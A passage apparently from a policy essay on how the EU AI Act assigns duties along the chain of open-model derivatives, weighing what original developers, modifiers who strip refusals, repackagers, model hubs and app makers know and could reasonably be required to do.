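| Original developer | How it trained the model and what the model can do | Training data, safeguards and license, but only before release |
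| Modifier | What the modification was for, and often whether the model still refuses | The modification, its description and whether to publish it |
| Repackager | Which files it converted | Whether the copy keeps the parent's name, warnings and license |
| Hub | What pages declare, and what users report | Required information, visibility, downloads and accounts |
| Deployer, such as an app maker | What the product is for and who uses it | The choice of model, tests before launch, filters and access to the product |

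The original developer can't know what each derivative will do, and making it liable for all of them could end open releases. But it can expect some people to remove the model's refusals. The Commission justifies new duties for very large modifications partly by saying that the original provider can't reasonably foresee the resulting change in risk, which suggests that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller modifications. This is a reason for the developer of a model with systemic risk to test a copy without safeguards before release.

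The person who modifies a model often knows the most about which safeguards were lost. A duty to name the parent model and disclose any deliberate weakening of refusals would take a few minutes to meet, so it would burden hobbyists much less than the EU's duties for providers. It would be hard to enforce against pseudonymous accounts worldwide. People who already write "uncensored" on the model page would comply, but those who want to hide the change could lie.

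Repackagers are easier to reach because there are few large ones. The software that converts their files could copy the parent model's name, license and warnings to the new page, so a repackager wouldn't need to understand the model. A hub could require this for uploads of compressed copies without waiting for a new law, and it could deal with a few accounts at a time.

A hub can't test millions of models, and the Commission treats whoever develops and uploads a model as its provider, not the hub. But once someone reports a problem, the hub knows about it and can act against every copy on its site. A duty to respond to credible reports within a set time would therefore suit a hub better than a duty to vouch for every upload.

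The app maker can best protect the app's users because it can test the finished product and add filters that users can't switch off. In the invented chain, the app maker's adapter for a friendly tone would fall far short of the one-third test. But the AI Act has separate rules for whoever puts an AI system on the market, and these depend largely on what the system is for.

Losing track of a model's origin creates legal problems for the app maker too. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer outside the EU can clearly exclude the EU market when it releases a model. If an app maker still sells a product containing that model in the EU, the app maker becomes the model's provider and takes on all of a provider's duties. An app maker that doesn't know which company made the model can't check for such an exclusion. The app maker also has a right to complain to the AI Office about a provider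 that breaks the rules, but a complaint is of little use if it can't name the provider.

Duties for app makers don't help when someone downloads a model with its safeguards removed and runs it at home, because that person can use the model without going through a company. The law can then only punish what the person does with the answers.
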